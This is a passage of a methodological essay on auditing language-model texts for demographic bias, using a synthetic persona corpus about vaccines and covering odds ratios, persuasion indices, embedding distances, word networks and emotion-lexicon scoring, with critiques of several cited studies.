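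Independent draws also complicate the comparison by sex. Neither exception involves gender identity, so the program presumably draws it without regard to biological sex. If the options were man, woman and non-binary, only a third of the male personas would be men. The female personas would have the same mix of gender identities, so an auditor would learn very little about men and women by comparing male with female texts. To compare men with women, an auditor should set both biological sex and gender identity, as Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella do in one of their example searches.

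Auditors can also check how the fields read together. One sample record describes a "33-year-old Native American female" in Washington DC, a widowed and unemployed retail worker. Ethnicity isn't among the 17 attributes, so "Native American" may only mean that her migration status is native and her city is American. If a model took it to mean an Indigenous woman, it would write a different text, and the auditor couldn't use an ethnicity field to explain the difference.

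### What random assignment makes possible

Political scientists often run conjoint experiments, in which respondents judge profiles, for example of election candidates, whose attributes are random draws. There are usually too many combinations to estimate the effect of each one, as *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains, so researchers estimate an average effect for each attribute instead. Hainmueller and colleagues introduced this quantity, the average marginal component effect, in 2014. In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), it is

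$$\mathrm{AMCE}(\ell,\ell_0)=\mathbb{E}_{A_{-j}\sim\pi_{-j}}\left[\bar{Y}(\ell,A_{-j})-\bar{Y}(\ell_0,A_{-j})\right]$$

For a vaccine audit, Ȳ could be the share of texts that recommend the vaccine, with ℓ as Hinduism and ℓ₀ as Islam. *A* stands for the persona's other 16 attributes and π for how often each combination of them occurs. This is the previous section's average of differences, but it weights each combination by π instead of equally.

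The program draws a new persona for every text, so CDS never contains the same persona with two religions. But because the program assigns religion at random, the Hindu and Muslim personas have roughly the same mix of ages, jobs and cities. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the effect in the formula.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) relies on this reasoning to make causal claims about a model's hotel recommendations. Its hotel profiles are synthetic and their attributes random, so nothing else can systematically explain why the model recommends hotels with a certain attribute more often. Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella, however, advise against causal readings of their own data unless a researcher isolates the attribute and uses a suitable design. The random draw arguably does isolate religion, but the resulting claim is only about how a word in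 the prompt affects a model's text, not how religion affects people.

The effect also depends on π, the mix of personas. If a model's texts for Hindu and Muslim personas differ by 10 percentage points in Rome and not at all in Mumbai, the average effect is 5 points when each city has the same number of personas. Weighting the cities by where Hindus actually live would bring the average close to zero. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who reports the 5 points should say that they come from a uniform mix.

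Education is harder to isolate than religion because it also changes the persona's occupation. Suppose the education field has no effect of its own, but personas with health jobs recommend the vaccine 20 percentage points more often than others. If 40% of graduates and 10% of non-graduates have health jobs, graduates will recommend the vaccine 6 points more often, and an auditor could mistake that difference for an effect of the degree.

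Vohra and Ravikiran ran into a similar problem in their hiring audit. The racial groups had received applications of different quality, which made two rewordings of the instructions seem to change how models treated the groups. The effect vanished when they compared the groups on shared applications, and it stayed near zero when they assigned every application to each group equally often.

The equivalent check in CDS is to compare personas who have the same occupation but different levels of education. This works only for occupations that occur at more than one level. If only graduates can have a job, generating more texts won't separate the effect of the job from that of the degree. The auditor can also report the combined effect of education and occupation, but in CDS this effect reflects the researchers' table of jobs, not a real labour market.

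City has the same problem with migration status, but it is easier to solve. Excluding immigrant personas means dropping about a fifth of the texts, and it removes any difference in migration status between the cities. The auditor can then separate the effect of city from that of country by comparing cities within a country, since the examples that Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella give include Rome and Bari in Italy, and New York and Washington DC in the United States.

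### How many texts are left for each comparison

A vaccine audit can use only an eighth of the corpus's 190,000 texts. Each of the 19 models has about 10,000 records. Half of them have personas, and a quarter of those are about vaccines, which leaves about 1,250 texts per model and 23,750 in total.

Suppose the corpus had 2 sexes, 5 levels of education, 6 religions and 10 cities, with every option equally likely. These numbers are only for illustration, but they give a realistic idea of how quickly the texts run out:

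| Comparison | Groups | Texts per group, all models | Texts per group, one model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex | 2 | 11,875 | 625 |
| Education | 5 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Religion | 6 | 3,958 | 208 |
| City | 10 | 2,375 | 125 |
| Religion and city | 60 | 396 | 21 |
| All four attributes | 600 | 40 | 2 |

If about half of the texts recommend the vaccine, a comparison of two religions across all models has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For one model the margin is about 10 points. For two religions in one city it is about 7 points with all models and 30 with one. The man in Rome, who is one of the 600 combinations, would have about 40 texts, and comparing him with his Muslim counterpart would give a margin of about 22 points. (These figures treat the texts as independent, which is optimistic when many of them come from the same model.)

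One of the researchers' searches gave similar numbers. They looked for vaccine texts by personas who were male, men, students, Christian and residents of Bari, with any level of education, and found 55, or about 3 per model. Splitting these over five levels of education would leave an average of 11 texts per level from all 19 models together.

Pooling the models makes the groups larger, but the average may not describe any single model. If one model writes more favourable vaccine texts for Muslim personas and another writes less favourable ones, the pooled difference could be zero. An auditor should at least check whether the difference has the same direction in each model. About 200 texts per religion and model are enough for this check if the effects are large.

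Attributes that the auditor isn't studying are also a problem in small groups. If each model writes only two texts as Hindu men with master's degrees in Rome, both personas might happen to be highly neurotic. Their texts could then look unusually anxious for a reason unrelated to religion, education or city. *LLM GerryMandering* tests whether an apparent effect of a combination of identities comes from the identity labels or from the other attributes of the personas in that group.

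*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* mostly avoids the problem by using few attributes, so covering every combination takes only 320 ratings per model in each setting. Ten texts for each of the 600 combinations in the table would require 6,000 vaccine texts per model, nearly five times as many as CDS has.

The other half of CDS consists of texts written in AI-assistant mode. These prompts contain no persona, so they don't vary within a topic, and each model answered the same vaccine prompt about 1,250 times. The differences between those answers show how much a model's texts vary by chance alone. Chance variation can't be measured this way for the persona texts, because their prompts almost never repeat. It might be larger or smaller when a model plays a person, so an auditor who applies the assistant-mode figure to persona texts is assuming that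 it is the same.

An equal split between the two modes also gives the assistant a larger share of the texts than it has in a sister corpus on mental health. CogNosco Lab's *PENSO Project Observatory*, the web page of the project behind CDS, lists 56,250 of that corpus's 75,000 outputs as having personas. The same proportion in CDS would have given about 35,600 vaccine texts with personas instead of 23,750.

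### What the prompt itself invites

Every record includes a reasoning summary, but the summary may not explain why one persona's text differs from another's. In the Washington widow's record on fake content on social media, the summary describes a perspective "rooted in personal experience and faith rather than technical expertise". An auditor might conclude from this that her Christianity shaped the opinion.

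The summary is weak evidence that the persona's attributes shaped the opinion. Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella describe it as a justification of how they did so, which means a model that follows the prompt will name some attributes whether or not they made a difference. The template also puts the summary after the opinion, so a model that follows this order has already written the opinion when it starts to justify it. The summary is therefore a second text based on the same persona, and a mention of faith in it is about as informative as one in the opinion itself.

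A better test is to change only the persona's religion, run the model many times with each version, and compare the opinions. If the opinions stay the same on average while the summaries switch from a Christian to a Hindu justification, the summaries are wrong about the role of religion. Religion may also change the opinions without appearing in any summary.

For the same reason, an auditor should analyse the opinions and the summaries separately. The summaries name the persona's attributes because the prompt requires it, so adding them to the opinions would make the groups' vocabularies look more different than they are. This would affect some models more than others, because most wrote opinions that were longer than their summaries, while Qwen 30B wrote longer summaries.

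The request for a justification may even change the opinions. The model receives it before writing the opinion, and having to explain how a persona's attributes shaped that opinion may lead the model to make their influence more visible. CDS can't show how large this effect is, since every persona prompt contains the request. Rerunning a few hundred of the prompts without the reasoning field would give an estimate.

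The tone label has a similar weakness. The model wrote it to describe its own text (for the widow, "Reflective, grounded, cautious, and personal"), and the prompt had already told the model to write in the persona's tone. Differences in tone between personas therefore partly reflect the model's ability to follow instructions, and they don't show that it would change its tone for a user who merely mentioned her religion.

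Some of the vocabulary also comes from the topic line. In the word network that Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella drew for the Hindu man in Rome, "vaccine" is linked to "manage" and "discussion". Both ideas are in the topic line that every persona received, so these links are evidence about Hindus or Rome only if they are more common for him than for other personas.

### A resource without a comparison of groups

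Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella describe the texts by the man in Rome, including their emotional profile, but don't compare them with texts by a Muslim in Rome or a Hindu in Bari. The CogNosco Lab page describes the main result as a reusable resource for such comparisons. The article leaves several questions to other researchers, such as whether personas with high neuroticism lead models to write more cautiously.

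The researchers tested whether the texts stay on topic, using the position of keywords such as "covid" and "vaccine" in the word networks. They say this doesn't validate the realism of the personas, the truth of the texts' claims or the texts' resemblance to any human population. They also warn that the texts may reflect the wording of the prompt, the training data or a model's safety training, and that combinations of sensitive attributes can amplify stereotypes.

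The dashboard that comes with the corpus lets a user filter the personas by religion and city, but it draws each figure from the text of the one persona the user selects. Someone who compares a figure for a Hindu with one for a Christian can easily forget that they are comparing only two essays. The two personas probably also differ in age, job and personality, and the temperature adds random variation. To compare the groups, the user has to download the data and analyse all the matching texts.

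CDS is probably most useful for finding effects that deserve a closer look, which an auditor can then test with counterfactual pairs. The code for generating the personas is public. Each model took about 1,200 minutes on average to write its share of the corpus, or roughly 7 seconds per record. An auditor could draw 500 personas, give each one six religions in turn, and have 3,000 texts from a typical model in about six hours. The slowest model, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek, took a week to write its share and would need about two days for the 3,000 texts.

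## Measuring how framing differs between groups

An auditor may have 500 vaccine texts for each of six religions to compare. Reading them carefully for differences in framing would take weeks, so auditors usually start with a program that turns the texts into numbers. It can count words, score how forceful a text's calls to action are, calculate how different two texts are, or map the connections between words in sentences. These methods measure different things, and any of them can show a difference where a reader would see none.

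### Comparing word counts

Vaccine texts for women may mention family more often than those for men only because they are longer, so auditors often compare a word's odds instead of its raw counts. The odds are the word's number of occurrences divided by the total occurrences of all other words. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, and it equals 1 when the word makes up the same share of the words in both groups' texts.

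*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) uses odds ratios to audit short persuasive messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote for men and women in four age groups. The messages are about energy and climate change, not health, and the audit compares only gender and age. Its methods would work equally well on vaccine messages written for people of different religions or levels of education, but its results may not carry over.

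The formula for a word is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{(E_m+s)/(T_m-E_m+s)}{(E_f+s)/(T_f-E_f+s)}$$

Here *E* is how often the word occurs in the messages to men (*m*) or women (*f*), and *T* is the total number of words in the comparison, for example all adjectives. The small smoothing constant *s*, usually 1, prevents a division by zero when a word never occurs in one of the groups.

In Islam's worked example, the adjective "driven" makes up 25 of the 500 adjectives in the messages to men and 10 of the 600 in the messages to women. The paper gives the odds ratio as about 2.47, but this is an arithmetic error. The smoothed odds are 26/476 (0.0546) for men and 11/591 (0.0186) for women, so the ratio is about 2.93. Without smoothing, it would be 3.1.

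Since "driven" is rare in both groups, an odds ratio of 2.93 means it is nearly three times as common in the messages to men. For common words, the odds ratio exaggerates the difference. A word that made up half of one group's adjectives and a quarter of the other's would be twice as common in the first group but have an odds ratio of 3.

Islam ran the audit with two kinds of prompt. The minimal prompts gave only the reader's gender and age group and the side to argue for, fossil fuels or clean energy. They produced 16 messages per model, too few to compare single words, so Islam grouped words into nine categories. "Agentic" words such as "assertive" and "ambitious" were more typical of messages to men, with odds ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 4.20 for Mistral and 1.44 for Llama. Words about home and family were more typical of messages to women in all three models, with ratios of 0.40 to 0.44.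 Words for ability were more typical of messages to women in GPT-4o, with a ratio of 0.33, but of messages to men in Llama, with a ratio of 2.66.

These ratios are weak evidence because each compares eight messages with eight others. If the messages to men contained just three agentic words and those to women none, the smoothed ratio would be a little over 4.

The ratios for age compare each age group with the other three combined. In every model, words expressing coldness have a ratio below 0.06 in all four groups. A category can't be rarer in each group than in the rest, so the calculation must contain a mistake.

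The richer prompts added one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. They produced 440 messages per model, enough to rank single words. GPT-4o's most typical words included "trailblazer" and "smart" for men, and "comfort" and "warm" for women. For Llama and Mistral, many of the top nouns named the reader's gender, such as "guy" and "brother" or "lady" and "sister". In a vaccine audit, "Hindu" would probably top the list for Hindu personas, so an auditor should remove such labels before ranking.

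Llama's list also has "midwest" and "southeast" as typical of men, and "northeastern" and "southern" as typical of women. Every region appeared equally often in the prompts for each gender, and a top ten has ten words even when the groups don't differ, so these words probably made the list by chance.

Word counts also don't show how a text uses a word. "Patriot" is among Llama's most typical nouns for men and "patriotism" is among those for women, which is weak evidence that the model appeals to patriotism more with one gender. In a vaccine text, "side effects are rare" and "nobody talks about the side effects" each add one to the count for "side effects". For any word with a large ratio, the auditor has to read a sample of the sentences that contain it.

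### Scoring persuasive force

Two vaccine messages can make the same points with the same feeling while one of them pushes the reader much harder. Islam's Persuasion Bias Index (PBI) is an attempt to measure this. It adds up three scores for each message:

$$\mathrm{PBI}=\frac{H-L}{H+L}+\frac{C-U}{C+U}+0.1\times N$$

The first score measures agency. *H* is the number of high-agency verbs, which present someone as being in control, and *L* is the number of low-agency verbs. Both sets of verbs come from an existing word list. In the second score, *C* is the number of markers of certainty, such as "will" and "must", and *U* is the number of hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps". *N* is the number of commands. The first two scores run from −1 to 1, and each command adds 0.1.

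The message "Protect your parents. The vaccine will lower their risk." scores 2.1 if "protect" is its only verb on the agency list and counts as high-agency. It gets 1 for agency, 1 for certainty and 0.1 for its one command. Changing "will" to "may" turns the certainty score into −1 and lowers the total to 0.1, a drop that would take 20 more commands to offset.

Islam calculated the index only for the messages from the richer prompts:

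| Model | Reader | Agency | Certainty | Commands per message | PBI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Women | 0.42 | −0.19 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | Men | 0.60 | −0.06 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | Women | 0.66 | −0.32 | 2.2 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 | Men | 0.50 | −0.18 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large | Women | 0.34 | −0.26 | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Large | Men | 0.30 | −0.14 | 2.1 | 0.23 |

The index is higher for men in all three models, though Mistral's gap is small enough to be due to chance. Certainty is the only component that is clearly higher for men in every model. Agency is higher for men in GPT-4o and, if anything, lower for men in the other two. Women get slightly more commands. Age has no consistent effect. GPT-4o's messages score higher for people aged 45 to 64 than for people over 65 (0.57 against 0.34), but Mistral's score lower (0.10 against 0.32).

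The certainty result depends on counting "can" as a hedge, which is questionable. One of Mistral's messages to women aged 25 to 44 begins "Join the future!" and continues, "Together, we can power our homes and careers with sunshine and wind." Most readers would call this message confident, but its index is −1.80, among the lowest for its group, and "can" accounts for one point of that. If models write "together, we can" more often to women, part of the certainty gap comes from that slogan rather than from hedging. Recalculating the index without "can" would show how large that part is.

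Short messages often contain none of the verbs on which the agency score is based. Only 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages contain a verb from the agency list, and only 70 of Llama's do. The published averages are possible only if the other messages were scored as zero, so for Llama the index mostly measures certainty and commands.

A health text that scores higher for certainty can be less accurate. For example, "the vaccine may cause a fever" is more accurate than "the vaccine will cause a fever" but scores lower. An auditor who finds more hedging in the texts for one religion should check what the hedges apply to. Hedging about rare side effects is correct, but hedging about whether the vaccine reduces severe illness would understate the evidence.

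The index's correlation with a standard sentiment score is between −0.05 and 0.11 in the three models, so a sentiment score would miss most of what the index measures. But Islam didn't test whether messages with a high index persuade anyone.

The paper also concludes that richer context amplifies the differences between groups. This may be true, but it never applies the same measure to messages from minimal and richer prompts. It reports odds ratios for word categories for the minimal prompts, and rankings of single words and the index for the richer ones. A fair test would need several hundred messages from each kind of prompt, all scored the same way.

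### Measuring the distance between texts

Word lists and the PBI find only the differences that their designers thought of. A distance between whole texts doesn't need a list. The program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The simplest kind of embedding counts each word. Others come from a neural network, which is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The cosine distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* is then

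$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. Dividing by it gives a long text and a short one a distance of 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions. If the lists are word counts, two texts that share no words have a distance of 1.

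Leaving out "the", the texts "The vaccine protects parents" and "The vaccine protects children" share two of their three words, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. "The vaccine harms parents" is also 0.33 away from the first text, although it means the opposite. A neural embedding might separate these cases better, but the distance would still be a single number, which shows that two texts differ but not how.

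When a model repeats a persona's label, the measured distance between texts can increase as if their content had changed. "As a Hindu, I trust the vaccine" and "As a Muslim, I trust the vaccine" give the same opinion, but if the program counts only "Hindu", "Muslim", "trust" and "vaccine", their distance is 0.33. Without the labels it would be 0. One label matters much less in a 300-word essay, but a model may repeat it several times. The auditor can replace the labels with a neutral word such as "person" and calculate the distance again. Words such as "temple" should stay, because mentioning a temple is part of how the text frames the topic.

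*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) uses a neural embedding of 768 numbers to compare replies from five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o wrote 100 social scenarios in which one person, Alex, talks to another, Blake. In half of them, Blake has power over Alex, for example as a supervisor who must approve a project. The models replied as Blake, with and without demographic labels for the two people. The abstract mentions nine demographic axes, but the paper lists eight, which matches the 112 versions of each scenario (111 pairs of labels and one version without labels).

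Blake's label changed the replies more than Alex's did. The model writes as Blake and addresses Alex, so this suggests that models respond more to a speaker persona than to an audience persona, at least in short dialogues.

Tan and Lee also looked for the labels that changed the replies least. These were mostly middle-aged, non-disabled, native-born, average-looking, centrist, Caucasian and atheist. They interpret these labels as the "default persona" that models use when the prompt gives no label. They also include male in the default, but the evidence for that is mixed. For Blake, "male" had the smallest distance in two models and "female" in two others.

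A small distance could also occur because some labels give a model little to write about. "Average-looking" suggests no particular opinion or turn of phrase, so a model might ignore it even if an average-looking speaker is not its default. Asking the model to guess who is speaking, as Tonneau and colleagues did with race, tests its defaults more directly.

The distances also don't show which replies are worse. Among the religion personas, the Buddhist Blake's replies were the furthest from the unlabelled ones in four of the five models. When GPT-4o mini judged how helpful, honest and harmless the replies were, the Buddhist ones did best in three models. The atheist replies, usually the closest to the unlabelled ones, did worst in all five.

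The largest distances between an old Blake's replies to a young Alex and the unlabelled replies show that one number can combine different kinds of change. In one scenario, with a distance of 0.623, Alex asks for feedback on a sensitive post. The unlabelled Blake is blunt but offers an honest opinion, while the old Blake calls Alex "honey" and says that Alex would be better off working it out alone. Tan and Lee focus on the patronising "honey", but the old Blake also refuses to help, which is arguably the more important change. Similarly, a health text could become friendlier in tone but leave out advice, and the distance wouldn't separate the change in tone from the missing advice.

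In four of the five models, distances between groups varied 3% to 42% more when Blake had power over Alex. In the fifth, Qwen 2, they varied 9% less. This could matter for texts in which a doctor makes decisions about a patient, though only ten of the 100 scenarios were about access to healthcare.

Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured distances between audience personas in *GPF-LIVENEWS*. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recent BBC and Reuters news items, with prompts such as "I am Y. Tell me how this news article X impacts me." Y was one of 42 identities, including seven religious labels and eight for gender and sexuality. For each news item and question, they averaged the distance over every pair of identities of the same kind, so each religion score is an average over 21 pairs.

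The mean was highest for gender and sexuality, at 0.070, but this isn't an estimate for sex alone because it also covers labels such as "Bisexual" and "Lesbian". The mean for religion was 0.040, and only political orientation, at 0.039, had less effect. The study compares urban and rural Americans, but not education levels or cities.

The type of question mattered about as much as the type of identity. Questions about actions and policies that would affect the user's life had a mean of 0.072, compared with 0.040 for questions about the user's worldview or values. Religion combined with worldview questions had the lowest mean, 0.026, although religion seems more relevant to values than to most other things. An auditor who asks only one vaccine question could therefore badly misjudge how sensitive a model is to religion.

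Models that repeat a user's labels in their replies probably inflate these scores. Haque and colleagues embedded the texts with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those found in few texts. "Hindu" is likely to appear in the reply to the Hindu user and in few others, so it gets a high weight. Labels for gender and sexuality, such as "Straight Female", are often longer and give a model more words to repeat. When the researchers used a neural embedding instead, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.82, and questions about action and policy still came first.

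In a control with meaningless labels, where users said they belonged to "Group A" or "Group B", the mean distance was 0.023, compared with 0.050 for the real identities. Almost half of the average score can therefore arise from labels with no social meaning. If the same 0.023 applies to both kinds of identity, subtracting it leaves 0.047 for gender and sexuality and only 0.017 for religion.

The standing instructions also encouraged differences, because they told each model that it was an expert in how news affects demographic groups and should avoid generic statements. Some of the variation came from errors. For example, a reply to a Hispanic user about an American football game said that the article didn't reinforce stereotypes about conservatives. Mixing up two users increases the distance as much as a real change in framing would. Haque and colleagues recommend using high scores only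 to select texts for people to read.

### Mapping which words go together

An auditor can read every part of a textual forma mentis network (TFMN), so it shows details that a distance leaves out. *Text-mining forma mentis networks reconstruct public perception of the STEM gender gap* (Stella, 2020) introduced the method in a study of about 10,000 tweets. *Forma mentis* is Latin for "mindset", but a network built from a language model's text is best read as describing the text, not what the model believes.

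Here are two invented sentences to build a network from: "The vaccine protects parents from danger. The vaccine carries a small risk."

The program first analyses the grammar of each sentence. It drops words with little meaning of their own, such as "the" and "from", reduces the rest to their basic forms, and links the words that depend on each other. Here it links "protect" to "vaccine", "parent" and "danger", "carry" to "vaccine" and "risk", and "small" to "risk". It then adds links between synonyms, such as "danger" and "risk", using the dictionary database WordNet. Finally, it marks each word as positive, neutral or negative, using people's ratings of nearly 14,000 English words.

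| Word | Linked to | Degree |
|---|---|---:|
| protect | vaccine, parent, danger | 3 |
| risk | carry, small, danger | 3 |
| vaccine | protect, carry | 2 |
| carry | vaccine, risk | 2 |
| danger | protect, risk | 2 |
| parent | protect | 1 |
| small | risk | 1 |

The degree of a word is the number of words linked to it, which are called its neighbours. The ego network of a word contains the word, its neighbours and any links between those neighbours, so the ego network of "vaccine" consists of "vaccine", "protect" and "carry".

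Stella links words by grammar because simpler methods, which link neighbouring words, can produce false connections. In the second sentence, "carry" and "small" become neighbours once the program drops "a". A simpler method would link those two and miss the link between "carry" and "risk", which is what the sentence is about.

A mindset stream consists of the shortest paths between two chosen words. The path from "vaccine" to "danger" runs through "protect", which fits the first sentence. But the shortest path from "parent" to "risk" runs through "protect" and then "danger", which makes it look as if parents need protection from the risk. The synonym link joins the danger of the disease in the first sentence to the risk of the vaccine in the second, even though the text contrasts them. The positive and negative marks can also mislead, because a word gets the same mark regardless of context.

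Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella demonstrate the method on the vaccine texts for male Hindu personas with a master's degree in Rome. The neighbours of "vaccine" include words from the prompt's topic line and "patience", which is among the words most strongly linked to it. Most of the neighbours are positive, and "anxiety" is the only strongly negative one. The researchers conclude that the texts acknowledge hesitancy about vaccines but don't explore it.

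The mindset stream from "vaccine" to "pandemic" passes through words such as "experience", "feel", "conversation" and "teach". The paper takes this as evidence that the text treats the subject more as a matter of personal and social dialogue than of medicine. That reading is reasonable, but the topic line invites a text about dialogue from any persona.

This network can't show that the persona's religion, education or city had any effect unless it is compared with a second network. Texts for Muslim personas in Rome might also connect "vaccine" with "patience" and "anxiety", in which case those links would reflect how the models write about vaccines in general.

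An earlier study from the same laboratory makes the general explanation more likely. In *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Franchino and colleagues (2026) built TFMNs from 33,000 texts about climate change, global warming and health misinformation, written by seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For each topic, six models each wrote 1,000 texts in English and five each wrote 1,000 in Italian.

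De Duro and colleagues asked each model what it thought about the topic and told it to answer according to its "inner beliefs". They deliberately left out personas to avoid the biases that a role can add. All the models still wrote very positively, which the researchers warn could play down serious problems. These models are older than most of those behind CDS, but if newer ones also write this way, an auditor should expect positive words around "vaccine" for a Hindu in Rome, a Muslim in Rome or no persona at all.

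Given identical prompts, the models also differed in style and pronoun use. An auditor who compares networks for two groups should therefore use the same models in the same proportions for both. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a difference between models for one between religions.

The two groups also need about the same amount of text, because each added text can link "vaccine" to new words and so tends to raise its degree. With 40 Hindu texts and 80 Muslim texts, "vaccine" would probably have more links in the Muslim network even if the framing were identical.

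It is fairer to build a separate network for each text and count the texts that contain a given link, rather than its total occurrences, so that one repetitive text can't dominate the result. Suppose "vaccine" is linked to "family" in 18 of 40 Muslim texts and 6 of 40 Hindu texts. The smoothed odds ratio is (19/23)/(7/35), or about 4.1. Links that come from the topic line, such as the one between "vaccine" and "manage", should be about equally common in both groups and so have a ratio near 1. For the remaining links, the auditor can read the sentences to see whether the family is a reason to get the vaccine or a reason to worry about it.

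## Measuring affective tone

A text that links "vaccine" to "family" can be calm or fearful in tone. A word network shows this only roughly, by marking single words as positive or negative. Auditors measure tone more directly with a sentiment score, an emotion word list, a trained classifier, or a second language model that rates the texts.

### Scoring the same text in different ways

VADER is a widely used sentiment score. Ten people rated each word on a scale from −4 (most negative) to 4 (most positive). sentibank, an archive of such dictionaries, puts the final list at 7,517 entries. The program looks up each word of a text, adjusts the ratings for negations and for intensifiers such as "very", and adds them up. It then converts the sum *S* into a score between −1 and 1:

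$$C=\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+15}}$$

Here is a short reassuring text: "The vaccine trains your body to fight the virus. It can protect your parents and reduce their risk." If VADER's ratings are 1.6 for "protect", −1.6 for "fight" and −1.1 for "risk", and no other word is on its list, the ratings sum to −1.1 and the text gets a mildly negative score of −0.27. Replacing "fight" with "recognise" raises the score to 0.13, although the advice is the same. If a model used fighting metaphors more often for male personas, VADER would make the texts for men look more negative.

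An emotion word list gives a more detailed result. The best known, EmoLex, covers over 14,000 English words and records which of eight emotions (joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation) people associate with each one. If it links "fight" to anger and fear, "risk" to fear, and "protect" to trust, fear is the most frequent emotion in the two sentences. A language model asked to name the emotion would probably answer "trust", because it can take into account that the body is fighting the virus and the risk is falling.

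### Tone and readability in one audit

*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) used VADER and a readability score on 1,320 simulated health conversations about 11 subjects, including depression, back pain and diabetes. Three OpenAI models each answered a neutral question on every subject 20 times, and a version that mentioned a social media influencer another 20 times. The audit didn't vary the user's sex, education, religion or city, but an auditor could use the same design with personas in place of the influencer.

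The readability score, Flesch Reading Ease, depends on the length of sentences and words:

$$F=206.835-1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. The sentiment averages below follow from the overall mean and the model effects in the paper.

| Model | Words per reply | Readability | Sentiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
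| GPT-4o | 227 | 26.7 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 305 | 41.8 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 423 | 42.8 | 0.46 |

Scherr concludes that the more capable models are easier to read but colder. The claim that they are colder is doubtful, because VADER doesn't measure warmth. A kind reply to someone with depression has to use the word "depression", which VADER scores as negative, and a longer reply will probably use it more often. The 11 subjects account for 38% of the variance in sentiment, which suggests that a subject's vocabulary strongly affects the score.

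VADER's formula also pushes long texts towards −1 or 1. If a text has 20 sentences and the ratings in each add up to 0.5, each sentence scores 0.13 but the whole text scores 0.93. Scherr's replies seem to have this problem. Their mean score was 0.68, so the standard deviation couldn't exceed 0.73. It was 0.61, which means many scores must lie near −1 or 1. If every reply scored −1 or 1, the averages would mean that 94% of GPT-4o's replies and 73% of GPT-5.2-thinking's were positive. NLTK, a software library that includes VADER, describes VADER's output as a score for sentences. An auditor with 300-word vaccine essays should therefore score each sentence and take the average.

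Mentioning an influencer lowered readability by about 3.7 points and had no clear effect on sentiment. But the two versions of a question often differed in other ways too. The neutral question about stress is about healthy ways to manage it, while the other version also mentions a digital detox retreat and crystals, which the model then has to discuss. The paper also reports that no reply reached the readability recommended for patients, a score of about 60 to 80, but the highest score in its own figures is 70.21.

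Scherr also had a trained classifier score every reply for six kinds of bias. Religion bias averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, although none of the questions mentioned religion. Within a subject, religion bias scores had a correlation of 0.86 with "length bias" scores. The classifier was evidently detecting some general property of the replies, and Scherr cautions that the scores don't confirm actual bias. Health auditors can't assume that a classifier measures what they want to measure just because its labels match.

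### The emotional flower

The CDS dashboard displays emotions as a flower with one petal for each of the eight EmoLex emotions. A program called EmoAtlas draws it by comparing the text with random words from the lexicon. Carrillo, Ianov-Vitanov and colleagues (2025), in *Textual forma mentis networks bridge language structure, emotional content and psychopathology levels*, describe the procedure:

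1. Count the words in the text that EmoLex links to at least one emotion. This number is *M*.
2. Count how many of them EmoLex links to the emotion of interest, such as trust. This number is *n*.
3. Draw *M* words at random from the lexicon, count the trust words among them, and repeat this many times.
4. Subtract the average random count, μ, from *n*, and divide by the standard deviation of the random counts, σ:

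$$z=\frac{n-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A z-score above 1.96 means that the text has significantly more trust words than a random draw, and a z-score below −1.96 means that it has significantly fewer. For the vaccine texts by the man in Rome, Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella report a z-score of 4.74 for trust, while fear, anger, disgust and sadness score below 1.96.

Like the word network for the same texts, this result needs a comparison group, because health writing may contain more trust words than a random draw regardless of the persona. *Emotional profiling and cognitive networks*, a study of 5,745 Italian news articles from 2020 and 2021, found significant trust and anticipation around vaccines in mainstream newspapers too. Using the same method, the study also found that after Italy suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021, headlines from outlets known for disinformation associated the word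 "death" with fear, while mainstream headlines did not. Making a separate flower for each group of texts can therefore reveal differences between them.

But the z-scores are comparable only if the groups have about the same number of emotion words. If *p* is the share of trust words among a text's emotion words and *q* is their share in the lexicon, then approximately

$$z\approx\frac{(p-q)\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

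Suppose *q* is 15% and *p* is 20%. With 100 emotion words, z is 1.4 and the petal is not significant, but with 1,000 words and the same mix of emotions, z is 4.4. A z-score of 4.74 could come from 100 emotion words of which 32% express trust, or from 1,000 of which 20% do. If an auditor has 40 texts by Hindu personas and 80 similar ones by Muslim personas, the z-scores for the Muslim personas will be about 1.4 times as large simply because there are twice as many texts.

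The procedure matches the random draws to the number of emotion words, not to the length of the text, so the flower shows the mix of emotions but not how emotional the text is. A 100-word text and a 500-word text with the same 30 emotion words get the same flower, although most readers would find the shorter one far more emotional. It is better to report, for each group, both the percentage of all words that carry an emotion and the percentage of those that express trust, fear and so on. In *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, Mohammad (2020), whose research produced EmoLex, also recommends using percentages and comparing texts. He advises describing the result as a difference in the use of emotion words, not in anyone's emotions. This advice is even more important when a model is writing as an invented person.

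### What the instruments miss

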